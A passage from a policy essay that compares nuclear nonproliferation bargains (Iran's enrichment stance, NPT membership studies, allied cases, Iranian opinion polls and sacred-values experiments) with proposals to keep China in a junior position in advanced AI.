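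Araghchi answered on 21 November that a formula was possible if the uranium stayed in Iran and Iran used it according to its own needs, "however we define them", as Europa Press' *Irán ve factible un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026) reports in Spanish. He also asked what use an agreement would be if the other side violated it two months later and the war resumed. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, he said that the June memorandum no longer held but that the American commitments in it did. By 5 December he was calling the memorandum an "available basis" for talks, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). A day later, in Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), he said that Iran did not trust the United States but had not ruled out diplomacy.

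### Equality or a weapons option

Iran may want the same treatment as other non-nuclear members, or it may be talking about rights in order to keep the ability to build a bomb. Its answers to the main proposals depended heavily on whether the restriction would end.

| Date | Proposal | Enrichment left to Iran | Duration | Iran's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2004 | Suspension during talks with Europe | None | While the talks lasted | Accepted; ended it in August 2005 |
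| August 2005 | Foreign fuel, technology and trade | None | No end date; review after ten years | Refused |
| July 2015 | Relief from sanctions | 5,060 centrifuges, up to 3.67 per cent | Ten to fifteen years | Accepted |
| February 2026 | Free fuel for research reactors | None | No end date | Refused; offered a pause of some years |
| April 2026 | An end to the war | None | 20 years | Offered fewer than ten years |

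This pattern fits the demand for equality well. Iran repeatedly accepted the permanent ban on weapons that applies to every state of its rank, but resisted a permanent ban on enrichment that would apply to Iran in particular. In 2004 it insisted that its suspension of enrichment was voluntary. Its offer to enrich to only 1.5 per cent also makes more sense as a way to preserve a principle than as a plan to make fuel or a quick route to a bomb.

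A patient government that wanted a weapons option might also have accepted a pause in enrichment and refused a permanent ban, since it could wait out a pause. Several of Iran's other acts fit that motive much better than a wish for equal treatment. Iran worked on weapons until 2003 and hid its first centrifuge tests. It built Fordow in secret until Western governments exposed the plant in 2009. It enriched uranium to 60 per cent, for which it had no convincing civilian use. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that Iran may have moved thousands of centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site that the IAEA has never inspected, though Iran denied any nuclear activity there. A state seeking only equal treatment had no need to do any of this, and Japan obtained its enrichment plants by cooperating with inspectors.

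But Iran did not use its option to build a bomb. After the 2015 agreement it shipped nearly all its enriched uranium to Russia, and American intelligence agencies found in 2025 that Iran was still not building a weapon. Iran had also discussed giving up its most highly enriched uranium, and in February 2026 it offered to dilute that uranium. This evidence suggests that Iran was not racing to build a bomb, but it may still have intended to stay a few months away from having one.

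The two motives probably worked together, as they did in India. Iran's government papers are closed, so nobody can check its public arguments against private advice like Husain's. Documents that Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018 describe the earlier weapons work but do not explain why Iranian leaders rejected later offers. Presidents with very different views all refused to end enrichment permanently, which suggests that the refusal did not depend on one faction. This is weaker evidence than the agreement among Indian prime ministers, because Ali Khamenei made the final decisions under all these Iranian presidents. His son has so far kept the same position.

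American conduct has made the motives harder to separate, because Iran has twice come under attack during negotiations and so has reason to keep something to bargain with. Since the war began, its hold on the Strait of Hormuz has also given it leverage. Alireza Salimi, an Iranian member of parliament, said the strait was now worth more to the country than an atomic bomb, according to Ara's *The agreement between the United States and Iran wins*. If Iran wanted enrichment only as leverage, its hold on the strait should have made it more willing to trade enrichment away. By early December it had shown interest in pausing enrichment and diluting its uranium, but it had not agreed to a permanent ban.

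## How many states accepted, and on what conditions

Most states have accepted second place in nuclear bargains, though China, France, India and Iran are exceptions. Knox and Squassoni (2021) count 57 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the end of 1970 and 191 half a century later. All but five of the 191 joined as non-nuclear-weapon states, which means 186 governments formally accepted the lower rank. The 186 include North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined.

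Most of the 186 signatories would never have built a bomb, so their acceptance is little evidence of what it takes to get a state to settle for second place. States that seriously considered a bomb are a better comparison. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. South Africa later dismantled its bombs, leaving nine nuclear-armed states, so 22 of the 31, about 70 per cent, have no bomb today.

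Signing the treaty was often the last step in giving up a weapons programme. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all had such programmes and stayed out of the treaty at first, according to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. They joined in the 1990s, after they had decided for other reasons to give up those programmes.

### What the statistical studies found

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, studied why some states sought a bomb and others did not, treating exploring, pursuing and acquiring one as separate steps. Their hazard models estimated the chance that a state which had not yet taken a step would take it in a given year. States were more likely to move towards a bomb if they were richer, faced more external threats, lacked a great power's guarantee and were less integrated into the world economy. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) tested programmes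 and finished weapons separately. Threats and technical capacity best explained which states had a programme, while threats, economic capacity and domestic politics helped to explain which had weapons.

Later studies disagree about how much protection discourages states from seeking a bomb. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined statistics with a history of South Korea and concluded that guarantees significantly reduce the tendency to seek one. Dan Reiter (2014), in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, found strong evidence that an ally's nuclear weapons on a state's territory reduce that state's motive to build its own, very limited evidence that alliances do, and none that an ally's troops do. He also explained that a threatened state might turn protection down because foreign weapons on its soil could drag it into someone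 else's war. De Gaulle had complained of a similar risk in 1958.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, studied how American sanctions affected nuclear programmes, using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new list of sanctions. In the late 1970s Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law. Miller found that sanctions have since failed to stop programmes already under way but have deterred states that depended on the United States for trade or protection from starting one. Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, an article about this research, reports that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple in the three decades after that. Sanctions do not explain the whole decline, because the NPT was also gaining members and the Cold War ended.

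Even a strong effect is small in absolute terms, because states so rarely start weapons programmes. About 150 countries observed for 50 years give 7,500 country-years, in which 17 programmes were started. The average country therefore has about a 0.2 per cent chance of starting one in any year, or 11 per cent over 50 years. A guarantee that halved the risk would reduce the 50-year figure to between 5 and 6 per cent.

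So few programmes were started that a handful of disputed cases can change a study's result. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, object that the dates when programmes began and ended are ambiguous, and that researchers seldom check whether other plausible dates would change their findings. Even the number of programmes is unsettled, since another summary of Bleek's paper gives sixteen. The studies also leave out prestige and the power of bureaucracies, as Montgomery and Sagan point out, so these studies cannot show that prestige was unimportant.

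In 2016, the political scientist Mark Bell retested the field's main explanations of proliferation, checking whether each survived changes to the statistical model and could predict cases that the model had not used. According to Solingen and Malnight's *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (2023), he found that none of the variables consistently explained or predicted proliferation. Bell did not conclude that threats and guarantees are irrelevant. A crude measure of threat may miss what a country's leaders feared, and weak correlations do not prove that a cause is absent.

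### Who gets a guarantee, and who gets a warning

Great powers tend to protect threatened states, which are also the most likely to want a bomb. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 states face a serious threat and 100 do not. A threatened state has a 40 per cent chance of starting a nuclear weapons programme, or 20 per cent with a guarantee, and a safe state has a 1 per cent chance. If half the threatened states receive guarantees, two of the ten protected states would start programmes, a rate of 20 per cent. Of the 110 unprotected states, four threatened ones and one safe one would do so, a rate under 5 per cent. Protected states would start programmes at more than four times the rate of unprotected ones, even though the guarantee had halved their risk.

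A researcher can correct for this bias only by measuring the threat well. The bias can also run in the opposite direction. If a patron protects only allies that have already agreed to do without a bomb, the guarantee will appear to have caused a decision that came before it.

The record of sanctions is skewed in a similar way. A government that expects sanctions to hurt it badly never starts a programme, so nobody imposes any, and a list of sanctions omits that success. The governments that do start expect to withstand the pressure. Iran's record may therefore be a good guide to how sanctions affect a state that has already decided to resist, but not to how they affect states in general.

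Solingen and Malnight interpret the link with trade differently from Miller. They connect decisions since the 1970s to abandon nuclear weapons with decisions to embrace the global economy. They argue that embracing it depends on whether supporters or opponents of openness are stronger at home, and that trade figures are a poor measure of this. South Korea, for example, still traded very little when its president, Park Chung-hee, chose an open economic strategy in 1964. But Park later started a nuclear weapons programme, so an open strategy was not enough to prevent one.

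### West Germany

West Germany faced the Soviet army across its border and had the money and scientists to build a bomb. It accepted its first limit in October 1954, when Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to make nuclear weapons on West German territory, though the promise did not cover weapons made elsewhere. In return, the allies let the country rearm and join NATO. After reports in 1956 that Washington was considering large troop cuts, Adenauer became more interested in a bomb. In 1957 and 1958 the French, Italian and West German defence ministers agreed to develop nuclear weapons together, but de Gaulle ended the project when he returned to power.

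Throughout this period, Washington protected West Germany by keeping a large army there and storing thousands of nuclear weapons, some of them for German forces to use if the Americans released them. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues from the history of 1954 to 1969 that this protection may not have been enough without an American threat to abandon West Germany militarily. The threat was powerful because West Germany could not have replaced the American army, and any attempt to build a bomb alone would have alarmed the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready.

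The NPT met bitter resistance in Bonn. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, compared it to the Treaty of Versailles, and officials worried that inspectors would pass industrial secrets to foreign competitors. The final treaty addressed several West German concerns. The superpowers' first joint draft had no time limit, but after Italy and West Germany pressed for one, the treaty was given a term of 25 years. European inspectors kept a large role in inspecting West German plants, and Article IV protected the civil nuclear industry. NATO had also created its Nuclear Planning Group, which gave West Germany a regular voice in discussions about nuclear weapons without control over them.

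Kurt Georg Kiesinger's government still put off signing. Willy Brandt became chancellor in October 1969 and signed on 28 November, and parliament ratified the treaty in 1975. The text had not changed since 1968, so domestic politics must explain part of the delay. The threats Gerzhoy describes can explain why no German government thought a national bomb was practical, but not why Brandt signed within weeks of taking office when Kiesinger had not.

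This case also counts against the strongest claims about status. West German politicians resented the inferior rank, both publicly and privately, yet the country accepted it once the terms protected its industry and its alliance. The treaty's time limit had also helped to win acceptance, but the other terms outlasted that limit, and in 1995 Germany supported extending the treaty indefinitely.

### South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and Sweden

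South Korea started a weapons programme after President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops in 1971. The United States found out and threatened the financing of a South Korean power reactor and the wider alliance. President Park ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the purchase of a French plutonium plant. Some secret work continued, which suggests that he gave in to the pressure but still wanted a bomb. Taiwan had strong reason to fear China's bomb, but American officials forced it to stop sensitive work in the 1970s. They did so again in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese scientist told them about the programme.

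Japan's officials privately studied a bomb in the late 1960s and decided against it. The government signed the NPT in 1970, stressing its right to withdraw, and waited six years to ratify while it negotiated inspection terms as favourable as Europe's. Sweden had no formal ally, and its military researchers had worked towards a bomb since the 1940s. But the governing Social Democrats were divided, the air force preferred to spend the money on aircraft, and Swedish leaders expected NATO to help in a war.

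| State | Joined the NPT | Protection | Pressure | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Signed 1969, ratified 1975 | American troops and nuclear weapons | Threats of abandonment | Enrichment and reactor exports |
| South Korea | Signed 1968, ratified 1975 | Defence treaty and American troops | Threats to reactor finance and the alliance | Power reactors, without enrichment |
| Taiwan | Signed 1968, ratified 1970 | American defence treaty until the end of 1979, then arms sales | Threats to nuclear supplies; closure of a research reactor | Power reactors |
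| Japan | Signed 1970, ratified 1976 | Defence treaty and American troops | Little in public | Enrichment and the right to reprocess plutonium |
| Sweden | Signed 1968, ratified 1970 | None by treaty; secret ties to NATO | Peaceful-use conditions on American fuel | Civil nuclear industry and strong conventional forces |

Most of these states received both protection and pressure from the same country, so it is hard to tell which kept them from building a bomb. Taiwan is the most informative case, because it still did not build one after Washington ended their defence treaty. Dependence on American arms seems to have restrained it even without a formal guarantee.

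All five also kept a nuclear industry, which made the sacrifice smaller but left some of them closer to being able to build a bomb. In their 2014 introduction to a collection of studies, Gartzke and Kroenig report evidence that technical help from the IAEA made weapons programmes more likely. Japan could build a bomb much sooner than most other states with the same junior legal status. It accepted that status partly because the treaty let it keep so much of the underlying capability, which Iran has also demanded to keep.

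### The superpowers as joint enforcers

American pressure worked better because the Soviet Union usually wanted the same outcome. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in a paper on collusion between the superpowers, argue that two common views of the NPT must both be true: it is a grand bargain that most members joined because it benefited them, and a cartel in which states with the bomb keep everyone else out. Some states would comply only under coercion, and neither superpower could coerce them if the other was willing to help them resist. But coercing everyone would have been too burdensome, so most states had to find the terms acceptable.

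The superpowers had learned to cooperate on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons after bad experiences with their own allies. The Soviet Union helped China build a bomb and then lost control of China, while France used its bomb to loosen its ties to the United States. In August 1967 Washington and Moscow presented identical drafts of the NPT. Ten years later a Soviet satellite found a nuclear test site that South Africa was preparing in the Kalahari. Moscow told Washington, and pressure from both stopped the test.

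Coe and Vaynman also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states stayed outside the treaty or broke it, and found support for their theory. They conclude that the treaty substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* questions whether statistics can isolate the treaty's effect, since programmes are secret and few have succeeded. States with no interest in a bomb were also the most willing to join, so members would have built fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty had done nothing.

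### Ukraine and Libya after disarmament

Ukraine sent its last warheads to Russia in 1996. It had never fully controlled them because Moscow held the launch codes, and building a working force would have taken time and money. In exchange, Ukraine received reactor fuel, debt relief, American aid and the promises in the Budapest Memorandum. When Russian troops seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine called for the consultations that the memorandum promised, but Russia did not attend.

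Nobody can know whether a Ukrainian arsenal would have prevented the war. Keeping one might have provoked a crisis in the 1990s, when the state was weak and badly needed foreign money. Still, the result is discouraging for any government considering a similar deal, because the assurances failed in the situation Ukraine had feared, and one of the three powers that gave them was also the most likely attacker.

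Libya gave up much less. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to surrender a secret programme that had bought centrifuges and a warhead design on the black market but was years away from a bomb. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In March 2011 NATO aircraft intervened in a Libyan uprising under a Security Council resolution to protect civilians, and rebels killed Gaddafi that October. Western governments had not promised to protect his rule, but North Korea and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had already cited Libya that spring as a reason not to disarm.

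Both governments wanted to justify their own programmes, and the lesson they drew was partly false, since Gaddafi had no bomb to give up. His case still reveals a flaw in the earlier worked example, which assumed that a junior state would survive a broken promise with a smaller income. In that example, five years of full payment made disarmament worthwhile even if the junior state was certain that the payments would then stop. Gaddafi received about seven years of better relations, but he did not survive the breach that followed.

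### Doubts among allies and members in 2025 and 2026

American allies have to ask whether Washington would still fight for them. In March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that his country should look into options related to nuclear weapons. Poland later joined the French exercises. In a report published by NTI, a task force urges the United States to make a new agreement with its allies on nuclear protection, with stronger conventional and missile defences and a fairer division of the work. The task force says that guarantees must move beyond their Cold War foundations to remain viable.

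Some Americans have suggested letting trusted allies build bombs instead. Dalton (2026) traces this idea to the early Cold War and quotes a 1965 rebuttal by William Foster, the arms control official. Foster doubted that Washington could choose which states got the bomb or stay out of a war that its nuclear-armed friends were fighting. The allies have so far looked for more protection, and none has left the NPT. But the statistical studies rely mostly on decades when American guarantees seemed firmer, so the same treaty may now restrain an ally less than their results imply.

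The document that failed at the Nonproliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026 would mainly have reaffirmed commitments that members made in 1995, 2000 and 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* (2026) reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four versions and then decided not to put the text forward for adoption.

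The American dispute with Iran stopped that text, but Chatham House also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. Nuclear powers also caused the two previous failures. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States blocked agreement in 2015, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. Members without nuclear weapons have few ways to enforce Article VI, yet only North Korea has left. The others may stay because leaving would harm them more than unequal treatment does, so staying does not show that they consider the bargain fair.

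### Why a great-power rival is a harder case

West Germany, South Korea and Japan accepted protection from one country against another. In an American bargain with China, the protector would also be the main threat. Washington could promise not to attack China, but it could not defend China against the United States. China would therefore receive something closer to Ukraine's assurances than to West Germany's guarantee, although it would keep its nuclear weapons as insurance against a breach.

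American pressure on China would be weaker too. Miller measures a state's vulnerability to sanctions by its economic and military dependence on the United States. Losing American trade could hurt China, but China has no American troops or defence treaty to lose, so the threat of abandonment that Gerzhoy describes would not apply to it.

In Coe and Vaynman's theory, a rival helps to hold other countries back. The United States and the Soviet Union did this together, but neither agreed to stay behind the other, and when they limited their own arsenals they aimed for rough parity. If the theory carries over to AI, it gives much more support to an arrangement in which China helps to enforce the limits than to one in which China is their main target. Without China's cooperation, smaller countries could play the two suppliers, the United States and China, against each other.

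Large states can accept second place. When Japan and West Germany ratified the NPT, they had the largest economies after the superpowers, and both could have built bombs. But they had lost a world war and lived under American protection for a generation. No independent great power has forgone nuclear weapons in exchange for a promise from its main rival.

Washington could offer a rival time limits, a right to withdraw and permission to keep a civil industry, because none of these depends on an alliance. Iran accepted strict limits under such terms in 2015, in a deal that included the United States, which it regarded as an enemy. These terms would make restraint easier for a rival to accept because the rival could later end it.

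## What surveys and experiments show about offers that imply inferiority

In the nuclear cases, governments usually changed several terms of an offer at once, so nobody can be sure which one mattered. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to see nearly identical deals and comparing their answers. Their participants were not negotiating for a state, but the results give some idea of how money or recognition changes people's reactions to the same concession.

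### Iran's nuclear programme as a sacred value

Psychologists call something a sacred value if people refuse to trade it for money or other material benefits, however large. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009) found that some Iranians saw their country's nuclear programme this way. A larger study, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010), recruited 1,997 Iranians online and asked 1,418 about nuclear energy and 579 about nuclear weapons. Fourteen per cent of the first group said that Iran should not stop developing nuclear energy "no matter how great the benefits are", and 13 per cent of the second group said the same about nuclear weapons.

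Each participant then saw one of three deals. In the basic version, Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes and surrender their facilities to the United Nations. The second version added $40 billion for Iran, and the third threatened more sanctions if Iran refused. Participants rated how much they would approve of the deal and how angry Iranians would be if their government accepted it.

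The payment and the threat had similar effects, so the researchers combined them in the analysis. Among people who held nuclear energy sacred, adding either one lowered approval and raised the anger they predicted. The result for anger is fairly solid, since a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 75 times. The result for approval is weaker, because it passed the usual threshold of one in 20 only because the researchers tested for a fall rather than for a change in either direction. Since the analysis combined the payment with the threat, the results also do not show that money alone offended anyone.

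An extra $40 billion made the other 86 per cent neither angrier nor noticeably more willing to accept, though people judging an imaginary deal for a whole country may not pay much attention to the sum.

Money and threats did not backfire when the deal was about weapons. Participants were also more likely to say that Iran needed nuclear energy to be treated with respect than to say it needed nuclear weapons for that. This fits Iran's long insistence on enrichment, but the contrast between energy and weapons is uncertain. Only 75 people in the weapons group held the value, and a direct test found no significant difference between the two patterns.

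The sample was far from typical of Iran. It was 83 per cent male, more than three-quarters had a degree and 44 per cent lived abroad. The value was more common inside Iran than outside it, and the people who held it felt closer to the government, so they may matter more in Iranian politics than a group of their size normally would.

The experiment has a more serious limitation as evidence about second place. Israel would have given up the same things as Iran in the basic deal, so the anger was not a reaction to ranking below Israel. The study tested whether people would sell something they cherished, which is only part of what a junior state has to do.

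### Money and recognition in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) used a similar design but also tested concessions by the other side. It surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All opposed the compromises in the study. "Moral absolutists", who also ruled out any trade, however great the benefit to their people, made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and more than 80 per cent of the refugees.

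In one version of the deal shown to settlers, Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank. A second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years. In a third, instead of the money, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. Israel would take in no refugees even under the basic deal, so this concession gave it nothing more in practice.

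Material benefits made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal, but softened everyone else's opposition. Some versions promised a life free of war and terrorism instead of money. Symbolic concessions reduced the absolutists' anger in all three groups. Among the students, they roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. If one student in five reacted that strongly to the basic deal, about one in nine would do so with the concession added.

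The concessions did not make participants more confident that anyone would carry out the deal, so neither greater trust nor Fearon's commitment problem can explain the drop in anger. Theories of status and fair treatment fit the drop much better.

In one version for students, the Palestinians would recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel. In return, Israel would recognise the Palestinians' right to a state and apologise for the wrongs done to them. No version offered an apology by itself, so its separate effect is unknown. Other versions used recognition alone, or had the adversary renounce a sacred claim of its own. Recognition and matching sacrifices therefore made painful deals less infuriating, but the participants had opposed these compromises from the start, and their reduced anger does not show that they would consent to them.

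Some evidence suggests that leaders think in similar terms. Ginges and colleagues quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, who said in 2006 that Israel should apologise for the events of 1948 before the two sides negotiated over the right of return. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Scott Atran and Robert Axelrod compared interviews with leaders in the conflict with surveys of their publics. But a leader who demands an apology may also be trying to win larger concessions or avoid negotiating.

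### Rejecting an unfair offer at a cost

The ultimatum game tests a simpler form of the same reaction, with real money. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts the division or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A second player who cared only about money would accept any positive amount.

Most people do not play this way. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40 per cent on average and responders rejected 16 per cent of offers. The rejection rate was low mainly because most offers were generous. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent, but that acceptance falls quickly towards zero for offers below 20 per cent.

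Half of the sums that Oosterbeek and colleagues studied were $10 or less, and people may be more willing to refuse a low offer out of pride when it means losing $2 than when it means losing a year's wages. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues tested this in Indian villages in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), using instructions that encouraged low offers. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a summary of their paper, reports that responders rejected more than a quarter of offers when the sum was about a month's income. When it was about a year's income, only one of 24 responders refused. With so few trials, the true rate could be as high as one in five.

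In an earlier Indonesian experiment, *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, Cameron (1995) raised the sum to three times a participant's monthly spending but found responders just as willing to reject an offer of a given percentage. However, Oosterbeek and colleagues also found fewer rejections for larger sums, and they list the published version of Cameron's study among those in which rejections fell. On balance, higher stakes probably make people more willing to accept unfair offers.

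States might still refuse more often than players do, because they usually lose less by refusing. A player who rejects an offer gets nothing, while a government that rejects a deal keeps its weapons or laboratories. In the earlier example, the junior state could turn down a gain of 15 and still have 30. A state that accepts junior status also loses something, and people seem to bargain harder over losses. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found that responders demand significantly more when the players divide a loss instead of a gain.

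Responders' sense of fairness depends partly on how the proposer got the role. In the usual game, the experimenter gives the players the money. Güth and Kocher report that when players bid for the roles at auction, equal splits almost disappeared and responders got about a third of the money. A leading state may likewise believe it has earned a larger share, but its rival may not agree.

### Iranian opinion on permanent limits

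The most useful poll on nuclear bargains asked Iranians about the same limits with and without an end date. For *Iranian Public Opinion Soon after the Twelve-Day War* (2026), the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM) polled 1,002 Iranians by telephone in September and October 2025. It asked them to imagine future talks in which the United States made certain demands in return for lifting sanctions.

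| American demand | Acceptable | Depends on the rest of the deal | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and inspections like those of the 2015 agreement, expiring after a number of years | 20.5% | 55.6% | 20.7% |
| The same limits and inspections, made permanent | 6.8% | 32.9% | 57.2% |
| A permanent end to enrichment in Iran | 3.5% | 19.6% | 74.6% |

Removing the end date nearly tripled the share who ruled the demand out, which matches the Iranian government's behaviour. Either wounded pride or distrust of the United States could explain the results in the table. A permanent promise to a government that respondents distrusted would be a bad bargain whether or not it implied inferior rank. Of the same respondents, 71 per cent had little or no confidence that the United States would keep an agreement, and 72 per cent said that any deal must exchange concessions step by step.

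CISSM also asked about a proposal that comes closer to equal treatment. States in the Middle East and North Africa would form a group whose members all rejected nuclear weapons, shared enrichment plants and checked one another. Seventy per cent of respondents supported Iran joining as a founder, and 26 per cent opposed it. Equality may explain part of this support, but so may the fact that Iran would keep access to enrichment. The pollsters did not ask about an unequal version for comparison.

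Some of these opinions are probably weakly held. In the same poll, 51 per cent wanted Iran to develop both nuclear power and atomic bombs, so at least a fifth of respondents must have supported the bomb and also a group that would forbid it.

### What people will tell a pollster

Another organisation got quite different answers. The Group for Analyzing and Measuring Attitudes in Iran (GAMAAN), a foundation registered in the Netherlands, asked Iranians whether they agreed that "to prevent another war, the Islamic Republic should stop enriching uranium". GAMAAN (2025) reports that some 47 per cent agreed and 36 per cent disagreed. This question offered peace instead of sanctions relief and did not say that the halt would be permanent, so the two polls may conflict less than they seem to.

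They also reached different people. CISSM had a random national sample and a 50 per cent response rate, but people may be cautious when talking to a stranger on the telephone. GAMAAN's latest survey recruited respondents through tools for getting around internet censorship, which probably attract more of the government's opponents. *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki, 2026) found in June 2026 that 59 per cent of its weighted sample opposed building nuclear weapons and 27 per cent were in favour. Even in this anonymous survey, a quarter would not say whether they had joined the protests that January.

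CISSM tried to measure how much respondents' caution distorted its results. It read half of them a list of four groups, including neighbours and drug addicts, and asked only how many they trusted. The other half heard the same list with the authorities of the Islamic Republic added. The average was 1.35 for the first list and 1.79 for the second, which implies that 44 per cent trusted the authorities. A second pair of lists gave 46.5 per cent. When CISSM asked directly, 51.5 per cent said they trusted the authorities, so fear may have inflated the direct answer by five to seven points. These estimates are imprecise, and answers about uranium could be more candid or less candid than answers about trust.

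People can also sincerely repeat what their government has told them. Dehghani and colleagues found that those who held nuclear energy sacred tended to live in areas with less access to Western media. Yet Iranians do not simply follow the official line. Support for building bombs as well as nuclear power rose from 36 per cent in 2022 to 51 per cent in 2025, while the government still denied wanting a bomb. War also affected opinion, and CISSM saw signs that Iranians had rallied round their leaders after the attacks of June 2025.

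People in a majority against a deal may oppose it for different reasons. Maleki found that 68 per cent of respondents thought the June memorandum with Washington did not serve the Iranian people. This view was common among the government's most loyal supporters and among those who wanted to overthrow it. Maleki suggests that the loyalists saw the memorandum as a compromise with an enemy, while the opponents thought it would help the regime survive.

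### South Korea and China

South Koreans can speak more freely, and their answers suggest that an ally's protection does not remove the wish for a national bomb. In December 2021 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American research organisation, found that 71 per cent wanted a South Korean bomb. Asked to choose between that and American nuclear weapons stationed in the country, 67 per cent preferred their own and 9 per cent the American ones. Those who preferred their own may have wanted equal standing, but they could also have doubted that the American weapons would stay or that Washington would use them. South Korea has nevertheless remained in the NPT. Its government has to consider sanctions and the alliance with Washington, while survey respondents can ignore both.

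None of these experiments or polls asked Chinese citizens or officials about a bargain over AI. A survey in China would also face more self-censorship than CISSM appears to have found in Iran. When Erin Baggott Carter and two colleagues asked Chinese citizens directly, about 90 per cent expressed support for the Communist Party, but estimated support in list experiments was between 50 and 70 per cent. Even candid answers would be a poor guide to Chinese policy, because the party's leaders would decide whether to accept a junior place in AI and could refuse without majority public support.

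## The junior place proposed to rivals in advanced AI

Several writers have proposed a bargain over AI that resembles the nuclear ones. None of these proposals is an official government offer. Most are clearer about what China should stop doing than about what it would receive, for how long, and what would happen if the United States broke its word.

### Amodei's offer of 2024

The most explicit proposal of second place came in October 2024 from Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, building quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority. It would also share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in exchange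 for their supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compared this sharing to Atoms for Peace.

The coalition's worst adversaries would come to the bargain last, after losing most of their friends. Amodei hoped they would then see that it was better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits" and avoid fighting a stronger enemy. He did not explain whether giving up competition meant training no frontier models, doing without advanced chips or also limiting their armed forces. He set no end date, and hoped that the democracies could turn their lead into a durable advantage. The coalition would be strong enough to enforce the rival's promise, but nobody would enforce the coalition's promise of benefits.

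Atoms for Peace is a better comparison for small countries than for China. Eisenhower wanted the Soviet Union to be one of the suppliers and did not ask it to stop making bombs. Amodei's terms for a rival are closer to Europe's open-ended offer of foreign fuel, which Iran rejected in 2005.

Amodei also hoped that AI would weaken autocracies from within. Democracies might provide information and AI services that autocratic governments could not block, and dissidents might use AI as an expert adviser. China's leaders could therefore see some of the promised benefits as a threat to Communist Party rule. Gaddafi's fate had already given autocrats reason to worry about what follows a deal, and Amodei's offer does not promise to leave a government in power.

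### A lead without an offer

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei proposed holding China back in AI but offered it nothing for staying behind. He argued that democracies should sell China no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. He thought this could delay China by a few years at most, because it would eventually make its own chips. Democracies could use those years to build powerful AI more carefully. He also wanted an international taboo on the worst uses of AI for repression.

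Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, develops this into a policy programme. It describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects transformative AI. In the scenario it prefers, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, closed off Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, and curbed "distillation attacks", in which Chinese laboratories use fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China matches a 2028 breakthrough only in 2029 or 2030. The paper estimated the lead in May 2026 at several months or more.

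In its paper, Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they would go best if the United States were far ahead. A large lead would also give Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade. But Anthropic does not say what Washington would give in return, so it describes a lead rather than a bargain. China promises nothing and can keep trying to catch up, as it did after Moscow withheld the sample bomb, so the arrangement would last only as long as the controls worked.

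Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to hold back, so it has a commercial interest in these policies as well as a security argument for them. The lead could still be a first step towards the bargain of 2024, with an offer to follow once China was weak enough to accept. But a country with a comfortable lead may see no reason to make the offer.

### When a leader would share technology

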